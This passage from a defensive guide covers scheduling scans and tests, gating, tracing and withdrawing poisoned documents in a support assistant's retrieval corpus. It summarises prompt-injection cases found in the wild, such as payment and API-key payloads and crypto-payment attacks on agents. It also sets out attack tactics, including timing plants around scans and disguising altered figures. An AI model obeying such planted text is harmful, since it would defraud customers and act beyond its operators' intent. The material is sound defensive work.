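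Most of $C$ is likely to be staff time. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the 40,000 chunks, someone has 400 alarms to review. At one minute each and $30 an hour, that costs $200. Suppose a hostile document arrives every 50 days on average ($\lambda = 0.02$) and costs $500 for each day it is live. Then $T^*$ is 6.3 days if scans never miss and 3.7 days if $d$ is 0.5.

Here is the daily cost at several intervals when scans never miss, leaving out the cost of removal time:

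| Days between scans | Scanning | Loss from hostile documents | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $5 | $205 |
| 3 | $67 | $15 | $82 |
| 7 | $29 | $35 | $64 |
| 14 | $14 | $70 | $84 |
| 30 | $7 | $150 | $157 |

The total changes slowly near the minimum, so the company can choose a convenient interval, such as a week. A more elaborate schedule wouldn't reduce the total much. Kaio and Osaki compared the exact best schedule for one kind of machine with three simpler approximations, which cost less than 0.5% more.

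$T^*$ doesn't depend on removal time, because each extra day of removal time adds $10 to the daily cost regardless of the interval. But cutting removal time from two days to one shortens the exposure window as much as scanning every five days instead of every seven.

### How much errors in the estimates matter

Because of the square root, a fourfold error in $\lambda$ changes $T^*$ only twofold. If hostile documents really arrive at 0.08 a day, the best interval is 3.2 days instead of 6.3. A company that keeps scanning every 6.3 days then pays 25% more than the minimum, again excluding the cost of removal. But a hundredfold error makes the interval wrong by a factor of ten and the cost about five times the minimum.

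Errors that large are easy to make when estimating $h$. Suppose a planted ticket reaches the prompt 50 times a month. If it makes the assistant give customers a fraudster's telephone number, and one in ten of them loses $3,000, the loss is $15,000 a month, or $500 a day. Now suppose the ticket instead makes the assistant request a false $50 refund 35% of the time, and an employee rejects 98% of those requests. The loss is then $17.50 a month, or about $0.58 a day, and $T^*$ rises from 6.3 days to about six months. The company should base the interval on the most harmful payload it considers realistic, which for this assistant is probably a wrong answer rather than a false refund.

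If the company can't put a price on the harm, it can limit exposure instead. Nakagawa (1980) did this for a standby generator by choosing inspection times that kept the chance of an unnoticed failure below a set limit. The average number of hostile documents live in the corpus at any moment is $\lambda$ times the mean exposure window, and the chance that at least one is live can't exceed that average. With $\lambda = 0.02$, a mean exposure window of at most 2.5 days therefore keeps the chance at or below 5%. If removal takes one day, the company has to scan every three days if scans never miss, or every day if $d$ is 0.5. The company still has to estimate $\lambda$ to use this rule, but not $h$.

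### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that each scan has an independent chance of finding a document that earlier scans missed. But a detector that always gives the same text the same score will miss the same documents every time. Suppose the detector always misses half of all hostile tickets, and each ticket stays in the corpus for 30 days before newer ones replace it. With a scan every 3.7 days, the formula predicts an average exposure of 5.5 days, not counting removal time. The true average would be about 16 days, and even daily scans would leave it above 15.

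A blind spot also lengthens the cheapest interval, whereas the formula shortens it when $d$ falls from 1 to 0.5. If repeated scans can't find the missed half, each scan prevents less harm, and the cheapest interval rises to 8.9 days. The company would do better to spend the money on a different detector. It can check for a blind spot by running the scanner twice on a copy that contains planted attacks. If the scanner misses the same attacks both times, scanning more often won't find them.

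An attacker may also choose when to add text. Someone who knows that the scan runs every Sunday night can plant text on Monday morning and get nearly a full week of exposure instead of the average three and a half days. If the company scans at a random time each week, an attacker who knows the rule but can't see the scans can expect at most 4.4 days of exposure on average. Attackers can also exploit the time it takes to remove planted text, for example by adding it just before a long holiday, when nobody is reviewing alarms.

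Hostile tickets may also arrive in bursts. One person can file 15 in an afternoon after years without any. An average rate describes that history badly. When staff find one hostile ticket, they should immediately search for others from the same account or on the same subject.

Finally, the company seldom knows $\lambda$ or $h$. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* notes that even for ordinary equipment, finding the best interval requires knowing how failures are distributed over time. Generator makers can collect failure records, but a company with a new support assistant has almost no record of attacks and may use public counts instead.

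### What is known about hostile text on the web

The best public count of web pages containing injections comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a co-author (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches by grouping and manual review and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million, spread over 285 of the 24.8 million hosts.

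That figure describes how much hostile text was present, not how fast it arrived. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then, and of those with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% did. A rough estimate from these shares is that between 636 and 1,076 pages gained their injection in the last three months, depending on whether the pages with no archived copy were new. That is 0.5 to 0.9 per million pages per quarter, not counting injections added and removed in between.

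*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl by Google, using monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so the increase can't be turned into a rate. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to influence search results, or messages meant to keep AI systems away. The few aimed at stealing data were unsophisticated.

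In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten live cases that the security company Forcepoint found. One contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another asked for a secret API key. Others were closer to jokes, such as a hidden request for a poem about corn. Sewani lists systems that index web pages for RAG among the possible targets, and thinks shared templates point to organised tooling. Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint examined, so these examples of what attackers write can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

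Later reports add signs of criminal interest. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler tried one attack on an agent running each of 26 models, and the agent paid when running four of them. Zscaler suspects the requested sums were kept small to avoid fraud alerts. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but not in the amount the site requested. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

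A survey by IRONSCALES, which sells email security, gives much higher numbers. Of 501 US technology and security professionals, 77% said an AI tool at their organisation had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% reported a confirmed case. But the question covers far more than planted instructions, and the answers don't include how many documents the tools read.

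### Why web rates don't transfer to a private corpus

The figure of eight per million is a count of text that had accumulated on the web, which differs in several ways from the rate for new support tickets. If we used it as that rate, the 1,000 tickets that arrive each day would give a $\lambda$ of 0.008 and, with the other figures unchanged, a $T^*$ of ten days.

The people who place injections on web pages differ from those who would place them in tickets. In the Common Crawl data of Khodayari and colleagues, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, often to deter AI crawlers or protect content. Comments and other user contributions, the closest match to tickets, accounted for only 1.8%, on 127 pages. That doesn't make tickets safer, because most web pages don't accept comments, and an attacker has less to gain from a comment on an obscure blog than from a ticket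 that could obtain a refund.

Attackers' aims also differ by source. Across all the sources Khodayari and colleagues searched, the most common type of payload was an instruction to produce garbage, usually to disrupt data collection. Only 13 of 15,387 injections tried to extract secrets, mostly from customer support systems. An attacker who plants text in a support ticket has chosen one company and probably wants something from it.

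The risk also depends on how a system processes pages. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical data a server sends with a page, so a crawler that keeps only the page's text would never store them. But converting pages to plain text, as many RAG systems do, can make the remaining injections more effective. In 1,300 trials with 13 models, 3.9% of the injections worked when the models read plain text, compared with 1.1% when they read the HTML. The models were only summarising pages, so these rates don't show what would happen in a support assistant.

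Searches for known phrases both overcount and undercount attacks. More than half of the initial matches in Common Crawl were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Palo Alto Networks begins an article on real attacks by telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it. But a search for stock phrases would miss a ticket written to look like an ordinary refund procedure. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because searches miss such disguised text and because a site can show hostile text only to certain AI agents.

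The partner pages are closer to the public web, but there are too few of them for a meaningful average. A familiar supplier isn't necessarily safe either. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud has said it will stop sending AI agents prompts that seek local data and operating instructions, which it had used as an anti-abuse measure.

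If the company's own scans find no hostile documents in 90 days, the 95% upper limit on $\lambda$ is about 3/90, or 0.033 a day, assuming that the scans miss no hostile documents and that these arrive independently. At that rate, $T^*$ is 4.9 days. If the scanner finds only 12 of 20 planted attacks, the limit rises to 0.056 a day and $T^*$ falls to 2.5 days. Both intervals are cautious because they use the upper limit on $\lambda$.

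### How often to run seeded-attack tests

A seeded-attack test, unlike a content scan, goes out of date only when something changes how the assistant would respond to an attack, so the interval between tests depends on how often changes cause regressions.

It therefore makes sense to count updates instead of days. Let $g$ be the chance that an update causes a regression, $L$ the expected loss per update period while the regression is open, and $S$ the cost of a test. If the company tests right after every $N$th update, a regression stays open for $(N-1)/2$ periods on average, assuming that the test detects it. The cost per update is about

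$$\frac{S}{N} + gL\,\frac{N-1}{2}, \quad\text{which is lowest at}\quad N^* = \sqrt{\frac{2S}{gL}}.$$

In this example, each day's tickets count as one update, 2% of updates cause a regression, and a live hostile document costs $500 a day while the assistant is vulnerable to it. If content scans keep the average number of live hostile documents at 0.05, an open regression costs $25 a day. An automated run of the regression set, at $6, should then take place every five days, and a full seeded-attack test, at $600, every 49 days. Most of the $600 pays people to write new attacks and read the results.

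In this calculation, how often the company needs to run each test depends on the other. A cleaner corpus reduces the loss from a regression, so the company can run fewer seeded-attack tests. It can instead run fewer scans if the assistant resists attacks, because a hostile document then causes a smaller loss. It shouldn't do both, because each reduction assumes that the company still runs the other test often enough.

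The weakest input is $g$, which the company has to estimate from its own runs before and after updates. If 30 updates cause no regressions, the 95% upper limit on $g$ is still 9.5%, so the company will need a few months of records to support a figure as low as 2%.

### A schedule for the support assistant

Text enters the manual and the partner feed at known times, so the company can scan it on arrival instead of waiting for the date the formula gives. Tickets arrive all day, and a day's tickets produce about ten false alarms, which together cost $5 to review. With $C = \$5$ and the other figures unchanged, $T^*$ is exactly one day, so a daily review is justified for new tickets even though a daily scan of the whole corpus isn't.

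| When | Source | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | Tickets | Scan each ticket on arrival | Any customer can file one |
| Each change | Manual | Scan the edited chunks; after a monthly release, also measure top-K turnover and run the regression set | A release may remove pages that kept a dormant payload out of the top five |
| Each change | Partner pages | Scan the changed pages right after the crawl | New text enters only at the crawl |
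| Each change | All | Run a full seeded-attack test after a change of parser, chunking, embedding model or language model; after a new tool permission, run a permission check and attacks that ask for the new action | These can undo a safe result when no document has changed |
| Nightly | Tickets | Scan recent tickets on the same subject together; staff review the alarms next morning | An attacker can spread one claim over several tickets |
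| Nightly | All | Run 20 seeded attacks on a fresh copy; search the live corpus for stray markers | Someone may have changed a setting without recording it |
| Nightly | All | Re-scan one-seventh of the stored chunks with the latest detector | An improved detector may find text that the old one missed |
| Weekly | Tickets and partner pages | Run the regression set after the crawl and again midweek | Fewer than 5,000 new tickets arrive between runs |
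| Weekly | All | Read up to 50 chunks that reached customers' prompts most often for the first time | A hostile chunk that the scanner missed does most harm if many questions retrieve it |
| Quarterly | All | Run a full seeded-attack test with new attacks and recent questions | The stored attacks go stale |
| Quarterly | All | Plant known attacks in a copy to measure $d$; reset detector thresholds on recent documents | Ordinary text changes, and error rates change with it |
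| Quarterly | Manual | Scan every page with a second kind of detector; review who can edit | A payload in a blind spot could stay in the manual for years |
| Quarterly | Partner pages | Check who owns each site and whether it now accepts comments | A list of approved sites doesn't show new authors |

The nightly re-scan covers a different part of the corpus each night and reaches every stored chunk once a week. Inspection procedures written for the US Federal Railroad Administration similarly divide equipment into groups, which staff inspect in turn over the full interval. Staff need to review an old alarm again only if the text or the detector has changed, which keeps the cost well below $200 a week. If neither has changed, the company can skip the re-scan, because it would only reproduce last week's scores.

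The weekly reading covers only frequently retrieved chunks because a random sample would rarely include a hostile ticket. If one ticket in 50,000 is hostile, a person reading 50 random tickets a week would find one about every 19 years.

A quarterly full test leaves a longer interval than the 49 days in the example, but this raises the cost by only about 19%, and a change of model or parser will often trigger a full test sooner. The company should run the quarterly test even after a quiet three months. Gavish (2026) makes a similar case for Google's office software in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, arguing that a developer can't solve injection once and leave it.

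A company that can't run the whole schedule could drop the nightly seeded attacks first, because a run of 20 attacks detects only large changes quickly and the regression set repeats the attacks that matter most. The company should keep the arrival scans and the tests after major changes, since they check where problems are most likely to begin.

### When to change an interval

The company can revise $\lambda$ using the number of hostile documents it finds each quarter, but small counts vary a lot by chance. At 0.02 a day, it should expect 1.8 in 90 days. If arrivals are independent, it will find none in about one quarter in six, so a single clean quarter is little reason to scan less often. Two clean quarters in a row would happen less than 3% of the time, so they would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. Finding five or more in a quarter would happen less than 4% of the time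 and would justify scanning more often. If several came from one person, the company should count them as one burst before recalculating.

| Sign | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more separate hostile documents in a quarter | $\lambda$ has risen | Shorten the scan interval |
| A customer finds hostile text before a scan does | The scanner has a blind spot, or scans are too far apart | Scan the document again; change the detector if it misses, shorten the interval if it doesn't |
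| The scanner finds fewer planted attacks than last quarter | $d$ has fallen | Repair the detector, and scan more often until then |
| A new tool, a higher refund limit or much more traffic | $h$ has risen | Shorten both intervals after testing the change |
| Stored attacks start working after routine updates | $g$ is higher than assumed | Run the regression set after fewer updates |
| No hostile documents for two quarters, with $d$ unchanged | $\lambda$ may be lower | Lengthen the scan interval |
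| No regressions in 60 or more updates | $g$ is probably below 5% | Recalculate $N^*$, and lengthen the interval if it has risen |
| Tighter permissions, confirmed by a permission check | $h$ is lower for actions, but not for false answers | Lengthen only if false answers do little harm |

News of more attacks elsewhere should shorten the interval only slightly. Even if the company's own $\lambda$ had risen by the same 32% as Google's malicious detections, $T^*$ would be 13% shorter, or 5.5 days instead of 6.3. A report of an attack on the same support software, or on a partner's website, is a much better reason to act, and the company should scan for that attack the same day.

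The company can leave an interval alone unless the new figures would change it by more than a factor of 1.5. An interval that is 1.5 times too long raises the cost by about 8%, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. The company should shorten an interval as soon as a sign appears, but wait for the quarterly review to lengthen one, because by then it will have a fresh measurement of $d$. Without that measurement, a falling count of hostile documents could mean that the scanner has stopped finding them.

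## Holding back and withdrawing documents

In the schedule above, software scans each ticket on arrival and staff review the alarms the next morning. If the assistant can retrieve tickets before that review, a malicious one flagged at 6 p.m. may keep entering customers' prompts all night. More frequent tests wouldn't help much, but the company can reduce this exposure by controlling when the retriever can return new text.

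### Three ways to publish new text

The simplest policy is to publish documents immediately and check them later or not at all. The strictest is to keep the assistant from retrieving a document until it has passed a check. Provisional publishing falls between the two. The assistant can retrieve a document immediately, but software hides it if it hasn't passed a check by a deadline.

Xu and colleagues designed a version of provisional publishing that fails closed, meaning that a document the checker never reaches ends up hidden. If a hidden document passes its check later, it returns as approved text, so no document gets a second unchecked period. Let $T_p$ be the deadline, counted from the moment the document becomes visible. Let $\delta_{\text{hide}}$ be the enforcement delay, the time from the deadline until the retriever actually stops returning the document. The time $E_u$ for which unchecked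 text is visible then satisfies

$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}.$$

The enforcement delay is usually short. In one database setup it was about 0.4 seconds at the 95th percentile, which matters for a one-second deadline but not for a 15-minute one. But the delay can be much longer if another part of the system keeps old search results. If the support assistant cached its results for an hour, a hidden document could keep reaching the model for up to an hour after the deadline.

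The bound also fails if the deadline timer shares a queue with the checker. Suppose a crawl brings in 3,000 partner pages at once and the checker takes ten seconds for each. The last page waits more than eight hours. If the job that hides expired pages is at the end of that queue, a 15-minute deadline has no effect. A separate timer hides unchecked pages on time, however far behind the checker is. In a simulation with a 50-fold backlog, Xu and colleagues found that unchecked text stayed visible for about one deadline period with a separate timer and about 50 periods with a shared queue.

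The timer protects customers by removing all unchecked pages, including good ones. In the example, the checker gets through 90 pages in 15 minutes, and the other 2,910 disappear until it reaches them. For pages already in the corpus, the company can avoid most of this loss by keeping last week's version visible until the new one passes.

### How much the deadline helped

Xu and colleagues compared the policies on 600 posts from old internet discussion groups, covering eight subjects. The planted passages repeated a chosen question and added assertive filler. The researchers ran five versions of the experiment with a badly backlogged checker and a one-second deadline, and counted how often the top five results for the chosen questions included planted text.

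| Policy | Median poisoned retrievals | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, never check | 49 | 42–49 |
| Publish at once, check later | 34 | 29–34 |
| Publish provisionally, with a deadline | 7 | 6–7 |
| Check before publishing | 0 | |

When the checker kept up, delayed checking and the deadline both gave a median of 3 poisoned retrievals, because the checks finished before the deadline. A deadline therefore protects against a backlog of checks. Its length matters, since a two-second deadline gave 14 poisoned retrievals and a 0.3-second deadline gave 3. The sevenfold gap between the first and third rows depends partly on how long the experiment ran. Without a check, nothing removes the planted text, so a longer run would have widened the gap.

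Checking documents before publishing them let no planted text through, but clean text took 6.3 seconds to appear under the backlog, compared with 0.62 seconds when the checker kept up. Provisional publishing made clean text visible within three milliseconds, but under the backlog every clean document the researchers followed passed its deadline unchecked and disappeared, typically for about five seconds. For a system that has to give consistent answers, a short wait at the start may be better than text that appears, disappears and comes back.

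The figures in the table assume a checker that makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues also built a real detector, which looked for passages that repeat themselves and measured how far each one lay from the nearest existing posts. It caught 125 of 128 new examples of the kind of attack it was designed for, but 4 of 64 examples of a variant with natural-looking cover text added. It also refused 65 of 320 clean posts (20%). At that rate, the company would lose 200 harmless tickets a day.

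The researchers then replayed the detector's decisions on 300 new documents. The detector approved 38 hostile documents, and all 38 were still visible at the end of the run, even under the policy of checking first. The bound covers only the time before a decision, so it doesn't protect against wrong decisions.

As in the tests by Sung and colleagues, planted text also appeared in the results for questions it wasn't written for. It appeared for 12% to 38% of unseen questions on the same subject and for none of 40 questions on other subjects.

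These experiments were small and ran mostly on one machine. They tested only retrieval, so they can't show how often a model would have acted on the planted text when generating an answer. A larger run with 100,000 embeddings tested the speed and accuracy of the search, but nearly all of them were artificial. The mechanism is simple enough that the bound should apply to a bigger system, provided that someone measures the enforcement delay there.

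### Choosing a policy for each source

For support tickets, checking first is the best choice. A ticket filed this afternoon is seldom needed to answer another customer's question within the hour, so the delay does little harm. The ten or so harmless tickets that the detector flags each day would wait until the morning review. The employee handling a ticket can still read it, because the policy affects only what the assistant retrieves.

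The partner pages can wait too, but some corrections to the manual are urgent, for instance if a published instruction turns out to delete customers' files. The company could publish such a correction provisionally and have a second employee read it within an hour or two.

None of this removes the need for seeded-attack tests, because a dormant payload may already have passed its check.

### Why a trusted source isn't enough

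A provenance check verifies a document's origin before admitting it. In a strong version, each author signs documents with a private cryptographic key, and software rejects any document whose signature is missing or doesn't match its text. Someone without a key can't add a page to the manual or alter one unnoticed.

Provenance checks fail against someone who is entitled to sign. Patil (2026) argues in *RAGShield* that an insider can change a number in a document and sign the result with a valid key, and the check will verify the signature and admit the document. Against that insider, a defence that relies only on provenance has the same attack success rate as no defence. Someone who steals an editor's password can do the same if the signing system accepts the password.

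Embeddings don't help much either. Patil changed a US tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. A filter that flags documents with unusual embeddings would detect almost no change.

RAGShield therefore extracts each amount or percentage, identifies what it refers to, and compares it with the value other documents give for the same item. Because tax figures normally change once a year, it also flags changes at unusual times of year. In 430 attacks built from real tax publications, it detected every altered number, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%.

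That perfect score came from a test in which every attack altered a figure that appeared in at least two places, so there was always something to compare it with. In a separate test of how well the method works with poisoned reference sources, it detected only 83% of the attacks even when the sources were clean. Attackers who knew the method could avoid it by writing "fifteen thousand" or "$15.5K", though Patil argues that a model is also less likely to repeat a number in such a form. The false-alarm test used 100 general encyclopedia passages with no government figures, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would block a legitimate correction.

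The support company could use a smaller version of the idea. Only a few facts would do serious damage if they were wrong, such as the billing phone number and the refund period. The company could keep these in a list that the manual's editors can't change, and hold back any document that contradicts it. That would catch a false phone number whether a fraudster put it on a partner page or an employee planted it, but it wouldn't catch a planted instruction.

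Provenance proves even less for tickets. A perfect record might show that a certain customer filed the text through the official form, but a hostile ticket can have the same record as an honest one. Xu and colleagues therefore require separate checks of source and content, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. Provenance records are most useful after an attack, when the company has to decide what else to withdraw.

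### What to do first after a failed test

If a seeded-attack test fails, the hostile text is something the testers planted in a copy of the corpus, so there may be nothing to withdraw. The company should undo the change that caused the failure, or switch off the refund tool until it has a fix. It should also scan the live corpus for real text that could exploit the same weakness.

If a content scan finds a real payload, the company should hide the text before investigating it. Hiding is quick and reversible, while deleting the document immediately could destroy evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a sample response plan for poisoned RAG systems, which a security team could adapt to its own tools.

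A system may still return a document after marking it as withdrawn. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store long-term memory for AI agents. They gave each one an old policy that allowed a harmful action and a newer policy that prohibited it. In two of the setups, the store marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it, ranked above its replacement. One did this by default, and the other only after the researchers changed a setting.

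Across nine models, agents using those two setups took the harmful action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37%, because nothing in the prompt showed which policy was old. When the store filtered out revoked records before the model read anything, agents never took the harmful action. A provenance check would have passed the old policy every time, because the organisation had written it.

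The company should confirm that the text is gone by searching for its exact wording through the assistant's own retriever, though it may have to wait a few seconds first. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 270 trials of deleting records from five vector databases, with a wait of two to five seconds on the cloud services. No deleted record appeared in the top 40 results afterwards.

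Mukkuzhi and colleagues also argue that a deleted record keeps influencing searches, because the top results changed more after its deletion than after the deletion of a similar record. But the similar record was outside the top five, so deleting it would normally leave the top five unchanged. The larger change may only be the next record moving into the top five.

### How much to withdraw

After finding one hostile document, the company can hide that document alone, everything that arrived in the same batch, or everything from the same source. In a test by Xu and colleagues, all three removed all the planted text, but they took out very different amounts of clean text with it:

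| Scope | Clean text removed | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Source | About 83% | Someone has stolen an account, or a partner's site is under an attacker's control |
| Batch | About 43% | One import or crawl looks suspect |
| Item | None | The company knows exactly which documents are hostile |

Hiding single items works this well only if the company has identified every planted document, and in a real incident it usually knows of only one at first. Xu and colleagues advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. If a ticket contains a payload, that means hiding all tickets from the same customer account, since one person may have filed 15. If an intruder used an editor's password, it means hiding every change made from that account since the password was stolen and restoring the earlier versions of those pages.

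A wide withdrawal, such as hiding a whole chapter of the manual, can bring a dormant payload into the top five, as any mass deletion can.

Some systems also search first and discard hidden chunks afterwards, which can leave the model with fewer than five. Xu and colleagues tested this approach with 30% of the collection hidden, fetching twice as many candidates as needed. Searches returned too few results 0.7% of the time when the hidden documents were scattered at random, and 8% of the time when they were on related subjects, as they would be after a chapter is withdrawn. Fetching four times as many candidates as needed solved the problem in their tests.

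### Finding the passage responsible

Sometimes the investigation starts from a bad answer, before anyone has found a hostile document. If the company logs which chunks went into each prompt, it only has to read those five. Otherwise, it has to rerun the retrieval, preferably on a copy of the corpus from the day of the answer, because the current corpus may return a different top five.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, automated this search in a system called RAGForensics. Given a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, it retrieves the top-K chunks. A language model then judges whether each chunk is meant to produce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. RAGForensics sets aside the flagged chunks and retrieves again from the rest until it has found K unflagged ones.

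The repetition matters because an attacker may have planted more documents than fit in the prompt. If eight hostile tickets target one question, deleting the five that reached the model lets the other three take their place in the prompt.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three question sets with three kinds of attack, one of which planted instructions. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. When attackers who knew the method put the correct answer in the planted texts to disguise them, it still missed less than 5%.

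*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between the planted text and the answer. Their newer system, RAGOrigin, also scores how closely each text matches the question and how much it contributes to the wrong answer. They report high accuracy against 15 attacks on seven datasets, though they had an interest in the comparison because they invented RAGOrigin.

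Both systems need someone to report a specific wrong answer. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that aim only to cause random wrong answers. For the support assistant, an unexplained refund request in the tool's log might serve as the "wrong answer", but neither study tested such actions.

RAGForensics can also show that there was no attack. After removing the suspect texts, the company asks the question again. If the assistant still gives the same wrong answer, the likely cause is something the model learned in training, and the company can restore any harmless text it removed.

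### Clearing the copies

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with persistent memory, points out that removing a document from the index leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries. *Lightfoot* (2026) describes a retrieval system designed for complete deletion, and its list of what to delete is a useful starting point: facts extracted from the document, passages and embeddings held in memory, log entries that cite the document's chunks, and topic summaries that drew on it.

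*Lightfoot* keeps a cached extraction if another chunk has exactly the same text. That makes sense when a customer asks for a document to be removed, but after an attack an identical chunk is probably a second copy of the payload, so the company should hide it too.

Cached answers are the most urgent to clear, because they can reach customers without any new retrieval. *FinCacheServe* (2026), a caching system for business documents, indexes answers by the documents they used, so when a document changes, the system discards only the answers that depend on it. A company without such an index can empty the whole cache and accept slower responses for a while.

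If the support assistant gave a customer the fraudster's telephone number in a ticket conversation, that conversation may also have entered the corpus as a new ticket. The company should therefore search the corpus for the number as well as for the document that first contained it.

The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing separately whether deleted text still affects answers, because a system can complete its task even while a deleted fact affects the result. It also recommends rebuilding the remaining store from sources the operator is still authorised to use. For the support assistant, a simple test is to repeat the questions that used to retrieve the payload and search the full prompts, including any summaries, for the payload's distinctive words.

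### Preventing a restored backup from undoing the withdrawal

Because a rebuild or a restored backup can bring withdrawn text back, Xu and colleagues advise keeping a revocation record for each withdrawn document and applying it during every restore and rebuild, for as long as any copy of the document exists. They didn't test this, so the company should restore a backup that contains a withdrawn marker and check that the marker stays hidden.

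A revocation record that holds only the hash of each chunk will fail when the chunk size next changes, because the same document will then produce different chunks with different hashes. The record should therefore also identify the original document, its source and the account that supplied it. These records prevent withdrawn documents from returning by accident, but the company still needs its scanner because an attacker can change one word of the payload and submit it again as a new document with a new hash.

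The company must also keep its revocation records outside the system that the backup replaces. If they are in the database, restoring last month's copy also restores last month's revocation list.

### Finding the harm and testing again

While one employee clears the copies, another should search the logs for every answer whose prompt contained the hostile text. A ticket retrieved 50 times in a month leaves 50 conversations to read, which is an afternoon's work. The company can then cancel false refund requests and warn customers who received a fraudulent number. This search must happen before anyone deletes log entries that cite the document. If the logs contain private data that the company can't keep, it can keep only the document's identifier and retrieval times.

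Withdrawing the document is a corpus update, so it needs the same tests as a mass deletion. The company should also place a harmless version of the payload directly in the prompt. If the assistant obeys it, the weakness remains, and another customer who files a similar ticket may succeed.

Once a fix works, the testers should add the attack to the regression set, along with at least one reworded version of the document and several other questions on the same subject, since planted text is often retrieved for those too. If the scanner passed the document, the company should also add it to the planted attacks used to measure the scanner. This will give a lower and more accurate estimate of the share of attacks the scanner finds.
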